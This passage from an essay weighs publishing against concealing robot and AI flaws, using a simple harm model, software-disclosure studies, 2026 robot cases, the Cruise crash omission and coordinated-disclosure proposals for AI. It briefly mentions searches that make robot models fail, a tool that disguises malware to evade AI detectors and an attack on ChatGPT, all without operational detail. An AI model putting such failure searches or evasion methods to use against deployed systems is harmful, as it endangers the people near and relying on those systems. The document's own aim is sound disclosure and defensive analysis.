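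A fix also has to reach the robots. Suppose a patch is ready after three months, but a tenth of the owners never install it and their robots remain vulnerable for all 36 months. The average exposure is then 3 + 0.1 × 33 = 6.3 months, and the harm from publishing is 63, only slightly below the 72 from concealing. If a fifth of the owners ignore the patch, the harm from publishing is 96, and concealing is better. If the fix requires replacing a camera by hand, more than a fifth of the owners could easily go without it.

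A flaw can be repaired even if it is concealed from the public. If researchers told only the manufacturer, and it produced the same fix for every robot in three months, the harm would be 2 × 3 = 6. This is the best result, but it depends on the manufacturer acting without public pressure.

Ordinary software provides some evidence on both quantities. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compared flaws made public through full disclosure with flaws disclosed in a more limited way. Full disclosure made attacks spread faster and reach more of the target population, and it raised the risk of a first attack. This supports the assumption that publication increases A.

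Multiplying by months may overstate the effect of time. *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea* cites a finding by Browne and others that the total number of exploits grows roughly with the square root of the time since disclosure. If harm from a published robot flaw followed the same pattern, 36 months of exposure would cause about 3.5 times as much harm as three months, not 12 times. Whether the flaw was fixed quickly or not at all would then make less difference to the total harm than it does in the model.

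### What the model leaves out

The model gives every attacker equal weight, regardless of how severe the harm would be. Eight new pranksters who stop delivery robots might do less harm than two saboteurs who already know how to make a robot arm hit someone. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that greater potential harm makes a wrong decision worse, whether that decision is to publish or to conceal.

It also leaves out the effect of warning owners, who can put up a fence, inspect incoming parts or keep strangers away from the robot even if nobody can fix the flaw. In the second situation in the table, these precautions would have to stop more than 80% of attacks to bring the harm from publication below 72. That might be possible in a locked factory, but seems unlikely for a robot on a public pavement.

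The safety gains from publishing can also be important, because a robot may fail in the same way by accident. Suppose accidents do as much harm each month as one attacker would. When a fifth of the owners ignore the patch, the average exposure is 9.6 months, so accidents raise the harm of publishing from 96 to about 106. Under concealment, accidents continue for 36 months and raise the harm from 72 to 108, so publishing does slightly less harm overall. Engineers who collect failure data mainly to prevent accidents have a good reason to count accidental harm.

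Finally, the model takes the date of the fix as given, although it depends on what the manufacturer wants. Shapiro and Siegel argue that private owners spend too little on protection when other people would bear much of the cost of an attack. Power companies, for instance, rarely kept spare transformers until many articles had appeared about how long it would take to replace one. A robot manufacturer might similarly delay a costly recall if it expected its customers to pay for most of the damage.

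Manufacturers have other reasons for secrecy. *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons* distinguishes keeping a secret for security from keeping it to stay ahead of competitors. A company that refuses to share its failure data may be protecting the public, its trade secrets or its reputation, and outsiders can't easily tell which.

Fear of blame also encourages secrecy. Shapiro and Siegel surveyed 186 US homeland security officials, and 53% thought a political backlash very likely if they released information about a weakness that someone then attacked. An official who kept quiet would probably attract less blame, because fewer people would know the official had a choice. A roboticist deciding whether to upload a dataset may face similar pressure.

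### The case for publishing

*Why I Believe Open Robotics Makes Us Safer, Not Less Safe* (2026), by an employee of the AI company Hugging Face, argues that secrecy mostly hampers researchers, regulators and independent safety experts, while people with bad intentions go on experimenting. If only the manufacturer can examine a robot, everyone else has to rely on the manufacturer's account of its safety. The article compares robotics with cryptography, where experts trust secret ciphers less than published ones that many people have tried to break.

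It also argues that open code does little to help dangerous people because they would still need motors, batteries and factories. This is a good reply to fears about homemade robot weapons, but not to fears about failure data, because somebody who wants to make an existing robot fail doesn't have to build one. The comparison with cryptography has a similar weakness, since replacing a broken cipher is usually much easier than replacing the cameras on thousands of robots.

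A US border programme provides better evidence for openness about physical systems. Shapiro and Siegel describe how Wein and Baveja used public performance data on the programme's fingerprint readers to show that terrorists could evade visitor screening by making their fingerprints harder to read. Wein and Baveja proposed asking people with poor prints to present more fingers, and the programme was adopting a version of this. The data could have helped an attacker, but independent researchers used it to find a remedy that the programme's managers had not looked for. A weakness in a robot's sensor might have an equally simple remedy, such as taking a second look from another angle.

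In *Why we release our security research* (2019, now on Elastic's website), researchers at the security firm Endgame defended releasing attack tools. They had published a program that disguises malware to evade AI-based detectors, along with the best defence they knew. Their conditions for a responsible release include early notice to those affected and a debate with people who have no stake in publication. They accept limits, since some attacks exploit human perception and cannot be patched, and they write that not every model needs to be readily available. By their standards, a group that released a way to search for failures in robot arms should also release the retraining method that fixes those failures.

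### The case for concealing

Shevlane and Dafoe provide the most careful argument for restraint, though they don't argue for secrecy in general. When a fix is impossible or too expensive, publication gives attackers something they can use for years and gives defenders very little. Publication is also irreversible, whereas a laboratory that withholds a dataset can still release it later.

*Protecting Sensitive Information*, an article on homeland security, makes a related case for voluntary restraint. It objects to using scientific openness or the public's right to know to justify publishing assessments that identify weak points in infrastructure or invent creative attacks. It argues that authors could show more discipline without harsh legal limits on speech. This argument applies fairly directly to a failure search, which in part invents such attacks, but much less to a collection of missed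 grasps.

Blaze replies that secrecy gives people time to fix a flaw, but that the lock trade went half a century without doing so. In the model's first situation, two attackers cause harm in every month of concealment, and after 15 months concealment becomes worse than publishing. Someone who withholds a robot failure therefore needs a reason to expect a repair before then, such as a manufacturer's agreement to fix it by a set date.

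This reply is much weaker if the flaw can't be repaired, because publicity then can't push the manufacturer to fix it sooner. Publicity can still help customers avoid the robot, but a warning that names the flaw without giving the conditions that trigger it could do the same.

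## What followed when robot flaws were published or concealed

Public records of robot flaws show roughly how often manufacturers fix flaws that others have published. They contain much less information about concealed flaws, which usually become known only when the concealment fails.

### Half of the recorded robot flaws have a confirmed fix

On 2 December 2026 the Robotic Hacking Community, a group with ties to the DEF CON hacking conference, opened a database of already public flaws in robots, drones and related AI software. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) reports the group's first analysis, which used data up to 16 November. Of 255 records specific to robots, 127 (49.8%) had confirmed evidence of a fix, compared with 90% for AI software.

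The article does not define "confirmed". A maker's announcement, a downloadable update and an independent test of that update would all be evidence of a fix, but the test would be much stronger than the announcement. None would show that owners had installed the update.

Some of the other 128 flaws may have been repaired, since a company that corrects its firmware without announcing it leaves little evidence for a database to confirm. If manufacturers had fixed 80% of the robot flaws, and 62% of those fixes had left public evidence, the database would show a fix for only about half. AI software is often open source, so anyone can look up when a repair was made, which could explain part of the gap between 50% and 90%. Some of the gap is probably real, since a robot is harder to update and test than a program on a server.

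VicOne, which sells security software for robots, helped to build the database and seems to have a larger role in the group than that. The group says on *robotichackingcommunity*, its page on the hacking-contest site CTFtime, that the researchers behind VicOne's laboratory organise its DEF CON event. VicOne also belongs to the international system that assigns numbers to software flaws. So one company receives reports of robot flaws, numbers some of them, helps to count them and sells protection against them. VicOne benefits if robots look badly defended, but that doesn't make the count wrong, and outsiders can check the open database.

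An outsider could exploit most of the flaws. Of the 1,134 records the group assessed, 897 (79.1%) describe flaws that an attacker could exploit over a network or from nearby, and only eight describe flaws that require touching the hardware. Among the 255 robot records, 167 describe flaws that require neither a login nor any action by the user. The group judged that 81 could seriously affect physical safety, though it stresses that this is its own analysis and not a count of attacks.

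The database contains only flaws that somebody made public, so it cannot show what would have happened if the finders had kept quiet. It omits flaws that makers fixed quietly after a private report, and flaws that makers know about but have ignored. A fair comparison would need makers' internal records of when they learned of each flaw and when they fixed it. Even then, finders may be more likely to publish when a maker has ignored them, which would make publication look less effective than it is.

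### A catalogue meant to press manufacturers

Alias Robotics opened its own catalogue, the Robot Vulnerability Database, in 2019, before the Robotic Hacking Community tried the same thing. The people behind the database had grown impatient with manufacturers. In *Robot vulnerabilities, contributing publicly, getting acknowledged and raising the awareness*, they quoted three unnamed companies at a 2018 robotics conference. One said it knew of reported vulnerabilities in its robots but left end users to fix them. Another said it didn't care about security, and the third said its robots had no flaws. Alias Robotics sells robot security and presumably picked striking examples, so the quotations are weak evidence about the industry as a whole.

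According to the post, this attitude came from a lack of official reports about robot flaws. Mayoral Vilches, Usategui San Juan and colleagues (2019) make a similar case in *Introducing the Robot Vulnerability Database (RVD)*, writing that vulnerability databases help researchers disclose flaws responsibly and make vendors more willing to address them.

Much of the early catalogue covered shared software rather than particular machines. Alias Robotics listed 236 weaknesses in ROS 2, an open-source framework that many robots run on. A repair to shared code can help many manufacturers, but each still has to add it to its own product. The catalogue was still in use in 2026, and OpenTrain, a site that tracks research code, lists the latest change to the catalogue's files as 28 May.

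Seven years later, about half of the robot flaws in the newer database have a confirmed fix. The two databases can't show whether this is an improvement, because they cover different products and use different rules, and nobody measured an industry-wide fix rate in 2018. Publicity may have helped, since one of the companies quoted in 2018 said it had fixed nothing.

### Unitree, Ghost Robotics and LeRobot in 2026

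Three disclosures in 2026 went very differently. They concerned the G1 EDU, a humanoid robot made by the Chinese company Unitree; the Vision 60, a four-legged robot that Ghost Robotics makes for armed forces and security teams; and LeRobot, Hugging Face's free software package for training and running robots.

| Product | Before publication | Publication | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unitree G1 EDU | Unitree corrected its cloud service in July | 27 August, by the researcher who found the flaws | Firmware with a reported fix on 1 September |
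| Ghost Robotics Vision 60 | No reported fix | An advisory from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity agency | No reported fix as of early December |
| LeRobot | No fix in the stable version | April | Fix for the stable version still pending in June |

A private report had probably already prompted most of Unitree's fixes, although the firmware's date makes it look as though publication forced the company to act within five days. The researcher, Olivier Laflamme, wrote that Unitree had prepared patches for most of the problems, according to *Баги в роботах Unitree G1 EDU позволяют получить root-права* (2026), an article in the Russian security magazine Хакер. Laflamme also praised the company's security team for responding quickly, and Unitree paid him $6,700 for the work. Publication may have brought the firmware release forward by a few weeks, or it may have had no effect on the timing.

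For several days, though, owners knew about the flaws but not which firmware version fixed them. On 28 August, The Hacker News could not verify any fixed version (*Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE*, 2026). On 2 September, Хакер still reported that Unitree had not said whether its public firmware contained the fixes. Modern Robotics & A.I. later gave the version number and a release date of 1 September, citing Laflamme, who had not tested the new firmware himself.

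The cloud repair was simpler because Unitree made it on its own servers, protecting every robot at once without any action from owners. It cut off the easiest way to reach the flaws inside the robot but did not remove them. SharkNinja did the same in July 2026 with a flaw that let one Shark robot vacuum send commands to others. The company says it completely addressed the problem, and there is no public evidence that criminals used the flaw.

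Strangers had been able to take over Unitree's robots by Bluetooth before. IEEE RAS's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* describes a flaw that other researchers disclosed in September 2025, which affected the G1 and three more models. It was also in the part of the robot that sets up the Wi-Fi connection. The publicity in 2025 evidently did not lead Unitree to find all the other flaws in that part. It may have helped Laflamme decide where to look, and it could have helped an attacker in the same way.

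The Vision 60 is closer to the case where publishing does the most harm, because INCIBE's public advisory covers three high-severity flaws and nobody has reported a fix. Owners can still keep strangers off the robot's network, but they needed some kind of warning to know to do that. A private notice might have reached most of them, though, because the customers are a fairly small and identifiable group. It's not clear how long Ghost Robotics had known of the flaws or whether INCIBE tried a private notice first, so the timeline alone isn't enough to conclude that publishing was a mistake.

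According to GCVE's *CVE-2025-10772* (2025), the finder of an earlier flaw in LeRobot had also contacted the vendor early and got no response. The record was public by September 2025 and noted that a demonstration of the attack existed. Because LeRobot is open source, any attacker could read the code, and users with the right skills could fix the flaw themselves, but other users would have to wait for Hugging Face.

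Universal Robots, which makes robot arms that work alongside people in factories, had a more orderly disclosure. According to TechRadar's *'Security of your network is essential to security of your robot'*, a researcher at the security firm Claroty reported a critical flaw through official US channels, and the company had a patch ready when the flaw became public. By then, nobody had reported an attack to CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. That is weak evidence about what happened later, when attackers knew of the flaw and some factories had yet to install the patch.

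These cases suggest that whether the maker cooperates and can fix the flaw on a server matters more than when the flaw is published. They can't prove this, because there are only a handful of them and the makers that cooperated might have acted just as quickly under any arrangement. The cases also all concern software, and no maker had to teach a robot to grasp differently or fit it with a new camera.

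### What Cruise left out

The best-documented example of a robot maker withholding information about a failure is Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors. On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her too and stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet.

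Cruise met officials of the California Department of Motor Vehicles the next day. According to the department's suspension order, the video Cruise showed them ended when the car first stopped, and nobody mentioned the second movement. The department learned of the dragging from another government agency and received the full video on 13 October. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's permits to run driverless cars in the state.

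Cruise disputed this account and said that it had shown the whole video. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm hired by Cruise, reported in January 2024 that staff had meant to rely on the video to show what happened, but that a poor internet connection may have kept officials from seeing all of it and nobody had mentioned the dragging aloud. The firm did not find that employees had set out to deceive regulators, but it blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators.

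Companies have to report serious crashes of automated cars to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. Cruise's first written reports left out the dragging, an omission that is harder to blame on a bad connection. In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty and accept closer supervision. That November it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to a $500,000 fine.

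The omission kept state officials from learning what they needed to decide whether the cars should stay on the road, and kept rival companies from checking whether their own cars would do the same thing. Cruise's software had mistaken the collision for a minor bump on the side of the car, after which pulling over would have been sensible. In November 2023, Cruise recalled 950 cars to change this behaviour and publicly explained the cause. It estimated that without the change, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury might happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles.

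Secrecy gave almost no protection against attackers in this case. To cause the failure on purpose, someone would have had to get a person under the front of a moving car, and anyone willing to do that would hardly need to know about the pull-over. The information was much more useful to regulators and engineers.

Cruise was protecting itself, though, which is quite different from responsible secrecy, such as a laboratory withholding a failure dataset from the public and sending it to the manufacturer. The case shows the danger of letting a company decide whether to disclose news that would hurt it, but it is not evidence of how well private reporting works.

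### Crash reports with the story removed

NHTSA publishes data from the crash reports it collects under a 2021 order. A company can ask the agency to treat three items as confidential business information: the version of the driving system, whether the car was in conditions the company designed the system for, and the narrative, a short written account of the crash.

Companies have used this option very differently. In the data that NHTSA released through 2025, Waymo's narratives were generally readable, while Tesla's carried a notice of redaction. A reader could learn the month and place of a Tesla crash, what the car hit and how badly anyone was hurt, but not the order of events. Without that order, a reader may be unable to tell whether a car was hit from behind while stationary or drove into a stationary truck, since both can appear in the data as a collision between two vehicles.

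NHTSA still receives the full text and can open an investigation or demand a recall, so redaction is much less serious than what Cruise did. But outside researchers, competitors and local officials lose the chance to spot a pattern the agency has missed, and riders cannot compare companies.

Redaction also withholds information from attackers, since a narrative might describe an object or a manoeuvre that confused the car. But companies request it to protect business secrets, and nobody has to show that the text would help an attacker. If security were the reason, an editor could remove the few sentences that describe a repeatable trigger and leave the rest. Waymo's narratives, by comparison, are readable, and no known attack has been traced to them, though this is weak evidence, as with the robotaxi incidents.

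### How publication changed patching and attacks in ordinary software

Researchers have studied disclosure much more closely in ordinary software than in robots, mostly with data from before 2017. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) found that, on any given day, a vendor that had not yet patched a flaw was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch once the flaw was public. Vendors also patched severe flaws faster, and open-source projects released patches faster than companies with closed code.

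This supports the claim that publicity makes companies act, and it gives a rough idea of the size of the effect. If the daily chance of a patch stayed constant, multiplying it by 2.5 would cut an average wait of ten months to four. In the attackers-times-months model, publication would reduce harm only if it multiplied the number of capable attackers by less than 2.5. The fivefold increase in that model's invented example would more than cancel the gain.

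It is harder to say how much publication increases attacks. *Does Information Security Attack Frequency Increase with Vulnerability Disclosure?* (Arora, Nandkumar and Telang, 2006) used records from decoy computers set up to attract attackers. On average, public flaws with a patch drew more attacks than secret flaws or public flaws without a patch. Attacks jumped and then gradually declined when a vendor patched a previously secret flaw, but fell when it patched a flaw that was already public.

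A patch therefore seems to reveal the flaw it fixes. Attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what changed, then attack people who haven't updated. A robot maker that silently repairs a flaw may still be alerting attackers to it, while its customers don't know the update is urgent. The effect is probably smaller when a maker retrains a neural network, because the change is spread over millions of parameters and doesn't point to one mistake. An attacker could still run both versions through a differential search like the one Lee and colleagues built for aircraft.

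### How long a flaw stays secret

Concealing a flaw protects people only until someone else finds it. Two studies from 2017 gave quite different estimates of how often that happens. *Taking Stock*, by Herr, Schneier and Morris, collected more than 4,300 flaws in browsers, Android phones and an encryption library, and counted those that more than one person had reported. It concluded that 15% to 20% of flaws have at least two independent discoverers within a year. For Android, the share reached 20% within 90 days.

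*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a study by Ablon and Bogart for the research organisation RAND, examined more than 200 exploits for flaws that the software's makers had not known about. A private group had collected the exploits over 14 years. The flaws stayed out of public view for 6.9 years on average, and in a typical year outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7% of them.

If the yearly rate of rediscovery stays constant, the RAND estimate implies a 16% chance that someone else will find a given flaw within three years, while the estimate by Herr and colleagues implies a 39% to 49% chance. Someone who withholds a robot failure for three years could be fairly comfortable with the first figure but much less so with the second.

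The studies measured different things. Herr and colleagues counted duplicate reports to developers who paid for or invited reports, so many people were searching the same popular programs. Ablon and Bogart studied flaws that skilled people had chosen for their usefulness in attacks, and some of these flaws may have been unusually hard to find. Both studies miss the case that matters most here, in which a second finder keeps the flaw secret and uses it.

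A public robot model such as OpenVLA probably resembles the popular programs, while the controller of a hospital robot, which few outsiders can test, may be closer to RAND's exploits. One recent case looks like rediscovery. In February 2026, Sammy Azdoufal, an engineer who wanted to drive his DJI robot vacuum with a games controller, found that he could also control about 6,700 machines belonging to other people. DJI told The Verge that it had been working on a fix before the problem became public, according to SlashGear's *Security Flaw Lets Tinkerer Accidentally Take Over An Army Of Robot Vacuums*. If so, an amateur came across the same weakness by accident even though DJI had not disclosed it.

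Azdoufal used AI for his project, and this is one reason to treat the older estimates with caution.

### AI systems now find flaws in code quickly

The people in the 2017 studies searched for flaws largely by hand or with simpler tools. AI systems have since become good at finding them. Modern Robotics & A.I. describes results that the AI company Anthropic published on 2 December 2026. When researchers gave its Claude models a body of code without hints, the models found 11 of 21 known historical bugs. This is an imperfect test, because some of the bugs may have been described in the models' training data. But Claude also found new bugs, including more than a hundred in one component of the Linux operating system.

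OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber helped the security start-up Calif find a serious flaw in Java, a programming language that most large companies use. Calif's chief executive, quoted in РБК-Україна's *GPT-6 Cyber знайшла небезпечну вразливість Java*, says that small groups now finish in hours what used to take large departments months, but that the models still need experienced people to direct them. He stands to benefit if people believe the first claim, and probably the second.

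Faster searching should make rediscovery more common. Two people who run the same model over the same code may find the same flaw, even if neither would have found it without the model. Companies that pay for bug reports are already struggling with duplicates. Ng (2026), in *AI is driving a flood of crypto bug reports*, reports that one such company, HackenProof, received about 6,100 reports a month in the third quarter of 2026, 2.4 times as many as the previous December. These companies receive a mix of genuine flaws, invalid reports and duplicates, and don't say how large each share is. Nobody seems to have repeated the 2017 studies to account for AI, so the current rate of rediscovery is unknown.

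So far, finding more flaws has not led to a matching number of attacks. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) cites a researcher at the security firm VulnCheck, who said AI was for now helping vulnerability research more than exploitation. The true share exploited could be higher than 1%, because many of the flaws were recent when the article appeared in July and some attacks go unnoticed.

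Attackers can also learn of a flaw before anyone publishes it. Kosli, a company that sells tools for tracking flaws, says that in October attackers tried to use two critical flaws in PHP, the language behind much of the web, four days before the flaws were made public (Kosli, 2026). Either the details leaked or somebody found the flaws independently.

Repair has not sped up as much. HeadTopics' *AI生成の“修正パッチ”、4回に3回は「欠陥あり」 1PasswordがChatGPT＆Claudeで6080件検証* reports that researchers at the password company 1Password asked two AI models to patch six complex, recent flaws and examined 6,080 attempts. Only 26% of the patches closed every route to the flaw without breaking the program. About half left the flaw at least partly open, and 4.5% added a new one. A plausible but wrong suggestion in the instructions cut the rate of complete repairs from about 25% to 7%. The researchers chose the six flaws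 for their difficulty, and a human reviewer would catch some of the bad patches, but that review takes work.

Companies and governments are trying to direct the benefit towards defenders. OpenAI limited its GPT-6 Astra model to reviewing and patching code after tests showed that it could develop exploits (The Hacker News, *GPT-6 Astra Scores 100% on ExploitBench as OpenAI Blocks PoC Exploit Requests*, 2026). The White House set up a clearinghouse to share and patch flaws that AI discovers (Hale, *White House launches 'Gold Eagle' cybersecurity clearinghouse*, 2026). These measures are for software, and neither would obviously cover a robot that drops slick boxes.

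### From code to physical failures

AI already finds software flaws in robots. In a March 2026 study, an AI tool called CAI did this with access to several consumer robots and their product names, but no documentation or earlier research. It is plausible that AI is reducing the expertise attackers need, and Azdoufal's vacuum also suggests this. One of the study's contributors, writing for the security firm IOActive (2026), goes too far in concluding that this expertise "no longer exists" as a barrier, since the tool still needed access to each robot. The contributor's co-authors at Alias Robotics also built the tool.

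It is much less clear that AI can find physical failures, such as an object that an arm will drop, as easily as flaws in code. An AI system searching code has the exact program and can often check in seconds whether a suspected flaw is real. To check a suspected physical failure, it needs the robot or a simulator that behaves like the robot. Each attempt takes longer, and a result from a simulator may not transfer to a real machine.

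Current models are also poor at operating robots. Báo Mới's *AI vẫn bất lực khi điều khiển robot* reports on Robots' Last Exam, a test whose first results came out on 28 November 2026. Nine AI models tried to complete 16 full jobs with a simulated humanoid in places such as cafés and warehouses, and none finished any of them. With free-floating grippers instead of a body, the best model, Claude Fable 5.2, completed five of the 16. It also completed 46 of 80 separate, shorter tasks.

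This is only indirect evidence about finding failures, because a saboteur could find them without an AI that can make coffee with robot arms. Kanwal and colleagues' search tool, FATE-VLA, used a small predictor, which could not have operated a robot itself, to find scenes that made robots fail. A language model that writes good code could probably set up a search like that, run it overnight and sort the results if it had a simulator and a working copy of the robot's controller.

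If so, AI reduces the skill needed to write a failure search, and the simulator and the controller become the parts that an outsider can't easily get. Releasing search code alone would then matter less than it used to, because many people could have an AI write something similar. More people could use an accurate simulator released with the real controller, so that kind of release would matter more. No one has tested this directly, but a trial that compared attackers with and without a release could do so if some of the teams were new to robotics and had help from an AI system.

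## Disclosure rules, and robot failures that have no patch

Someone who finds a robot failure has to decide whom to tell, and when, without knowing how much the information would help an attacker. People who find software flaws usually follow coordinated disclosure, in which they tell the maker first and the public after a fix or a deadline. This works well for flaws that a patch can remove, but many robot failures have no patch, and some have no obvious maker to tell.

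### How coordinated disclosure works

A typical disclosure has five steps:

1. Private report. The finder tells the maker what the flaw is and how to reproduce it.
2. Acknowledgement. The maker confirms that it has the report, tries to reproduce the flaw and decides whether to accept it.
3. Fix. The maker writes and tests a patch while the finder keeps quiet.
4. Deadline. The finder has named a date, often 90 days after the first contact, for publishing the flaw whether or not a fix exists.
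5. Publication. The maker releases the patch and the finder describes the flaw. The flaw usually gets a number in CVE, the international catalogue of software flaws.

Without the deadline, a maker might put off the repair indefinitely. Mayoral Vilches and colleagues write that security researchers generally expect pressure for timely fixes to shorten the period in which attackers can use a flaw. They modelled the policy for their Robot Vulnerability Database on that of Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software.

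Under their policy, the 90 days begin with the finder's first message, so a maker can't delay publication by failing to reply. The finder can publish when the 90 days are up. Before then, the finder can ask a coordinator, such as a national computer emergency response team (CERT) or the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, to approach the maker.

A maker may also reply but reject the report. In *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) write that the finder can then only go public and campaign for recognition. This seems too strong, since they also describe ways to appeal within the CVE system and on the commercial platforms that handle flaw reports.

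The procedure can work for AI models. Cattell and colleagues cite researchers who found an attack on ChatGPT, told OpenAI privately and published after 90 days. OpenAI ran the model on its own servers, so the researchers knew whom to tell, and OpenAI could change the model for everyone at once.

### The dispute over deadlines in robotics

Alias Robotics brought the 90-day deadline to robotics in 2018 and 2019, while it was setting up its database. In his doctoral thesis, *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity*, Mayoral-Vilches (2025) explains that the company wanted to balance users' need for a quick repair against the time a manufacturer needs to make one. It also hoped a fixed date would push manufacturers to improve how they handled reports, which many had delayed or neglected.

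In 2020 Open Robotics, the organisation then in charge of the robot software ROS 2, published its own disclosure policy. According to Mayoral-Vilches, the policy set no deadline, departed from the usual practice of assigning CVE numbers and did not explain how Open Robotics would check reports. It also discouraged researchers from publishing technical details for teaching purposes, though he thinks they should publish them once a fix is out. The policy mentioned a safe harbor, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who act in good faith, but he doubts it was effective. He adds that Open Robotics left out suggestions from the ROS 2 security group, which had drawn on Alias Robotics' earlier work.

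Several research groups, including people from Alias Robotics, then bypassed the policy and took their findings directly to CERTs. Some of the flaws affected many ROS systems. Open Robotics replied publicly that responsibility lay with the companies that make DDS, the communication software ROS 2 relies on. Mayoral-Vilches accuses Open Robotics of playing down the problem.

He gives only one side's account, and he isn't neutral, since he is a founder of Alias Robotics and a grant to the company paid for part of his research. Open Robotics had some merit in its reply, because it could not repair other companies' code. But robot builders choose ROS 2 and may hardly know that it contains DDS, so they would probably look to Open Robotics for a warning.

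Mayoral-Vilches describes the dispute as between policies that put users first and those that put makers first. His argument for deadlines is strongest when the maker could produce a fix but has little reason to hurry. He also reports that some makers expect researchers to hand over their findings without pay or credit, sometimes under threat of legal action, which discourages reporting. A deadline doesn't solve that problem, and it may make a hostile maker more likely to take legal action.

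### One failure taken through the procedure

Suppose a university group finds that a robot arm often lets go of boxes with shiny lids too early. The arm runs on a public VLA that six manufacturers have each retrained for their own machines. The group has recorded 300 failures of various kinds and wants to publish them as a dataset.

The private report stalls because there is no single maker to notify. The VLA's developers may not know who uses it, since anyone can download it. Even if the group finds all six manufacturers, it can't assume that all their arms have the problem. Fu and colleagues found that one pattern had very different effects on related models with different training. The group would need to test all six arms or ask the companies to do so. The more people who hear of a failure, the harder it is to keep secret.

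If the group tells only one company about a flaw, the others may never hear of it. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw.

Even if one manufacturer replies, the report may stall again at the acknowledgement stage, because the company can say that dropping a box is not a vulnerability. The CVE system defines a vulnerability as a problem that results from an exploitable weakness and harms the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a component. Someone could exploit this failure by supplying shiny boxes, but it is debatable whether a dropped box makes the arm less "available".

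There is little precedent to settle the matter. In 2024 Cattell and colleagues could point to only two CVE entries for machine-learning systems. When researchers found a way past Cylance's malware detector, CERT issued a notice, but the flaw did not get a CVE number. A CVE record would also give little indication of how dangerous a robot's flaw is. Mayoral Vilches and colleagues argue that the standard severity score for software flaws does not account for how a robot interacts with people and its surroundings, and their database adds a score designed for robots.

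The manufacturer may also fail to reproduce the problem. Suppose the arm drops one shiny box in five and one ordinary box in fifty. An engineer who tries ten shiny boxes has an 11% chance of seeing no drops, and could then wrongly reject the report. An engineer who tries ten ordinary boxes has an 18% chance of seeing at least one drop, so a single drop proves little. Cattell and colleagues point out that users expect learned models to make some mistakes. A report that a spam filter missed one email is of little use, but a report of an easy way around the filter is valuable. The group therefore has to show that shiny lids make drops much more common.

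The other 299 failures make this step slower still. If an engineer needs half a day to reproduce each failure, all 300 take 150 working days, but 90 calendar days include only about 64. The group could help by sorting the failures by cause before sending them. If the 300 failures have 12 causes and the engineer tests three examples of each, the work takes 18 days. People who find software flaws rarely need to do this sorting, because they usually report one flaw at a time.

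The fix may take much longer than the tests. Cattell and colleagues list retraining a model, changing its design and redefining its purpose as possible remedies. In this example, the VLA's developers might retrain it first, after which each manufacturer would have to repeat its own training and safety tests. If the camera cannot tell a lid from a reflection, the arms may need another sensor. Redefining the purpose would be quicker, since the manufacturer could tell customers not to use the arm for shiny boxes. Mayoral Vilches and colleagues describe a similar remedy in a record about ABB, a large maker of industrial robots, where customers got a warning about the risks but the product did not change. A warning may be enough in a warehouse that chooses its own boxes, but it won't stop someone who sends shiny ones on purpose.

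If the failure still exists when the deadline arrives, the group has to either publish it or break its own rule. The attackers-times-months model can roughly compare the harm from each choice. It assumes that two attackers know of a concealed flaw and ten know of a published one, and that a concealed flaw lasts 36 months if nobody pressures the maker. The harm from concealment is therefore 2 × 36 = 72. If the group publishes after three months and the fix arrives in month T, the harm is 2 × 3 + 10 × (T − 3), which is less than 72 only if T is below 9.6.

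If the retraining takes nine months from the first report, publishing on day 90 gives a harm of 66, only slightly better than the 72 from silence. Waiting for the fix would reduce the harm to 18 if the manufacturers still finished in nine months, but without a deadline they might not. A longer deadline, agreed with the manufacturers and tied to stages of the retraining, would probably work better than either 90 days or none. If the repair needs new sensors on thousands of arms, T could easily exceed 9.6 months, and a strict 90-day rule would then do more harm in this model than silence.

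Publication is also a problem because the group can say only that some arms built on a certain VLA may drop some boxes, whereas a notice about a software flaw can list the affected versions and the version that fixes it. Mayoral Vilches and colleagues complain that CVE entries on robots often omit the version of the robot or component. The group could not supply the version here, because only the manufacturers know which model is in which arm.

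### Proposals to extend disclosure to AI flaws

Several proposals would adapt the procedure to AI. They could remove some of these obstacles for robots, although they were written mostly with chatbots, image generators and similar software in mind.

Cattell and colleagues would ask whether a model's behavior is a flaw, rather than whether it is a vulnerability. They define a flaw as any unexpected behavior that the model's stated purpose and limits don't allow for. The developer would have to publish a model card, a document that sets out what the system is for, how well it should perform and which known problems the developer will not fix within the next year. Someone who found a flaw would submit example inputs and the outputs that the model should not have produced. The developer would check the examples and compare them with the card. If the developer rejected the report, the finder could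 appeal to an independent panel, which could examine the developer's confidential data.

This would help the university group. If the manufacturer promised on the arm's card that the arm could handle cardboard boxes of any finish, the early drops would count as a flaw, and nobody would need to argue about availability. But a manufacturer could avoid that by excluding shiny lids from the card. Cattell and colleagues propose a partial remedy for general-purpose models: a clause that would bring a use within the card's scope once enough customers have adopted it. That threshold might be hard to set for robots, since a model may be in only a few hundred machines.

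They also suggest that software should automatically check each reported example, and recheck it after every update in case the flaw returns. For a chatbot this could be as simple as resending the same text, but for a robot it requires a machine and a supply of boxes, or a simulator that reproduces the failure. Failure simulators are well suited to this, and a manufacturer could run one privately. The manufacturer would have to keep the results private too, because they would show an attacker what each update had fixed.

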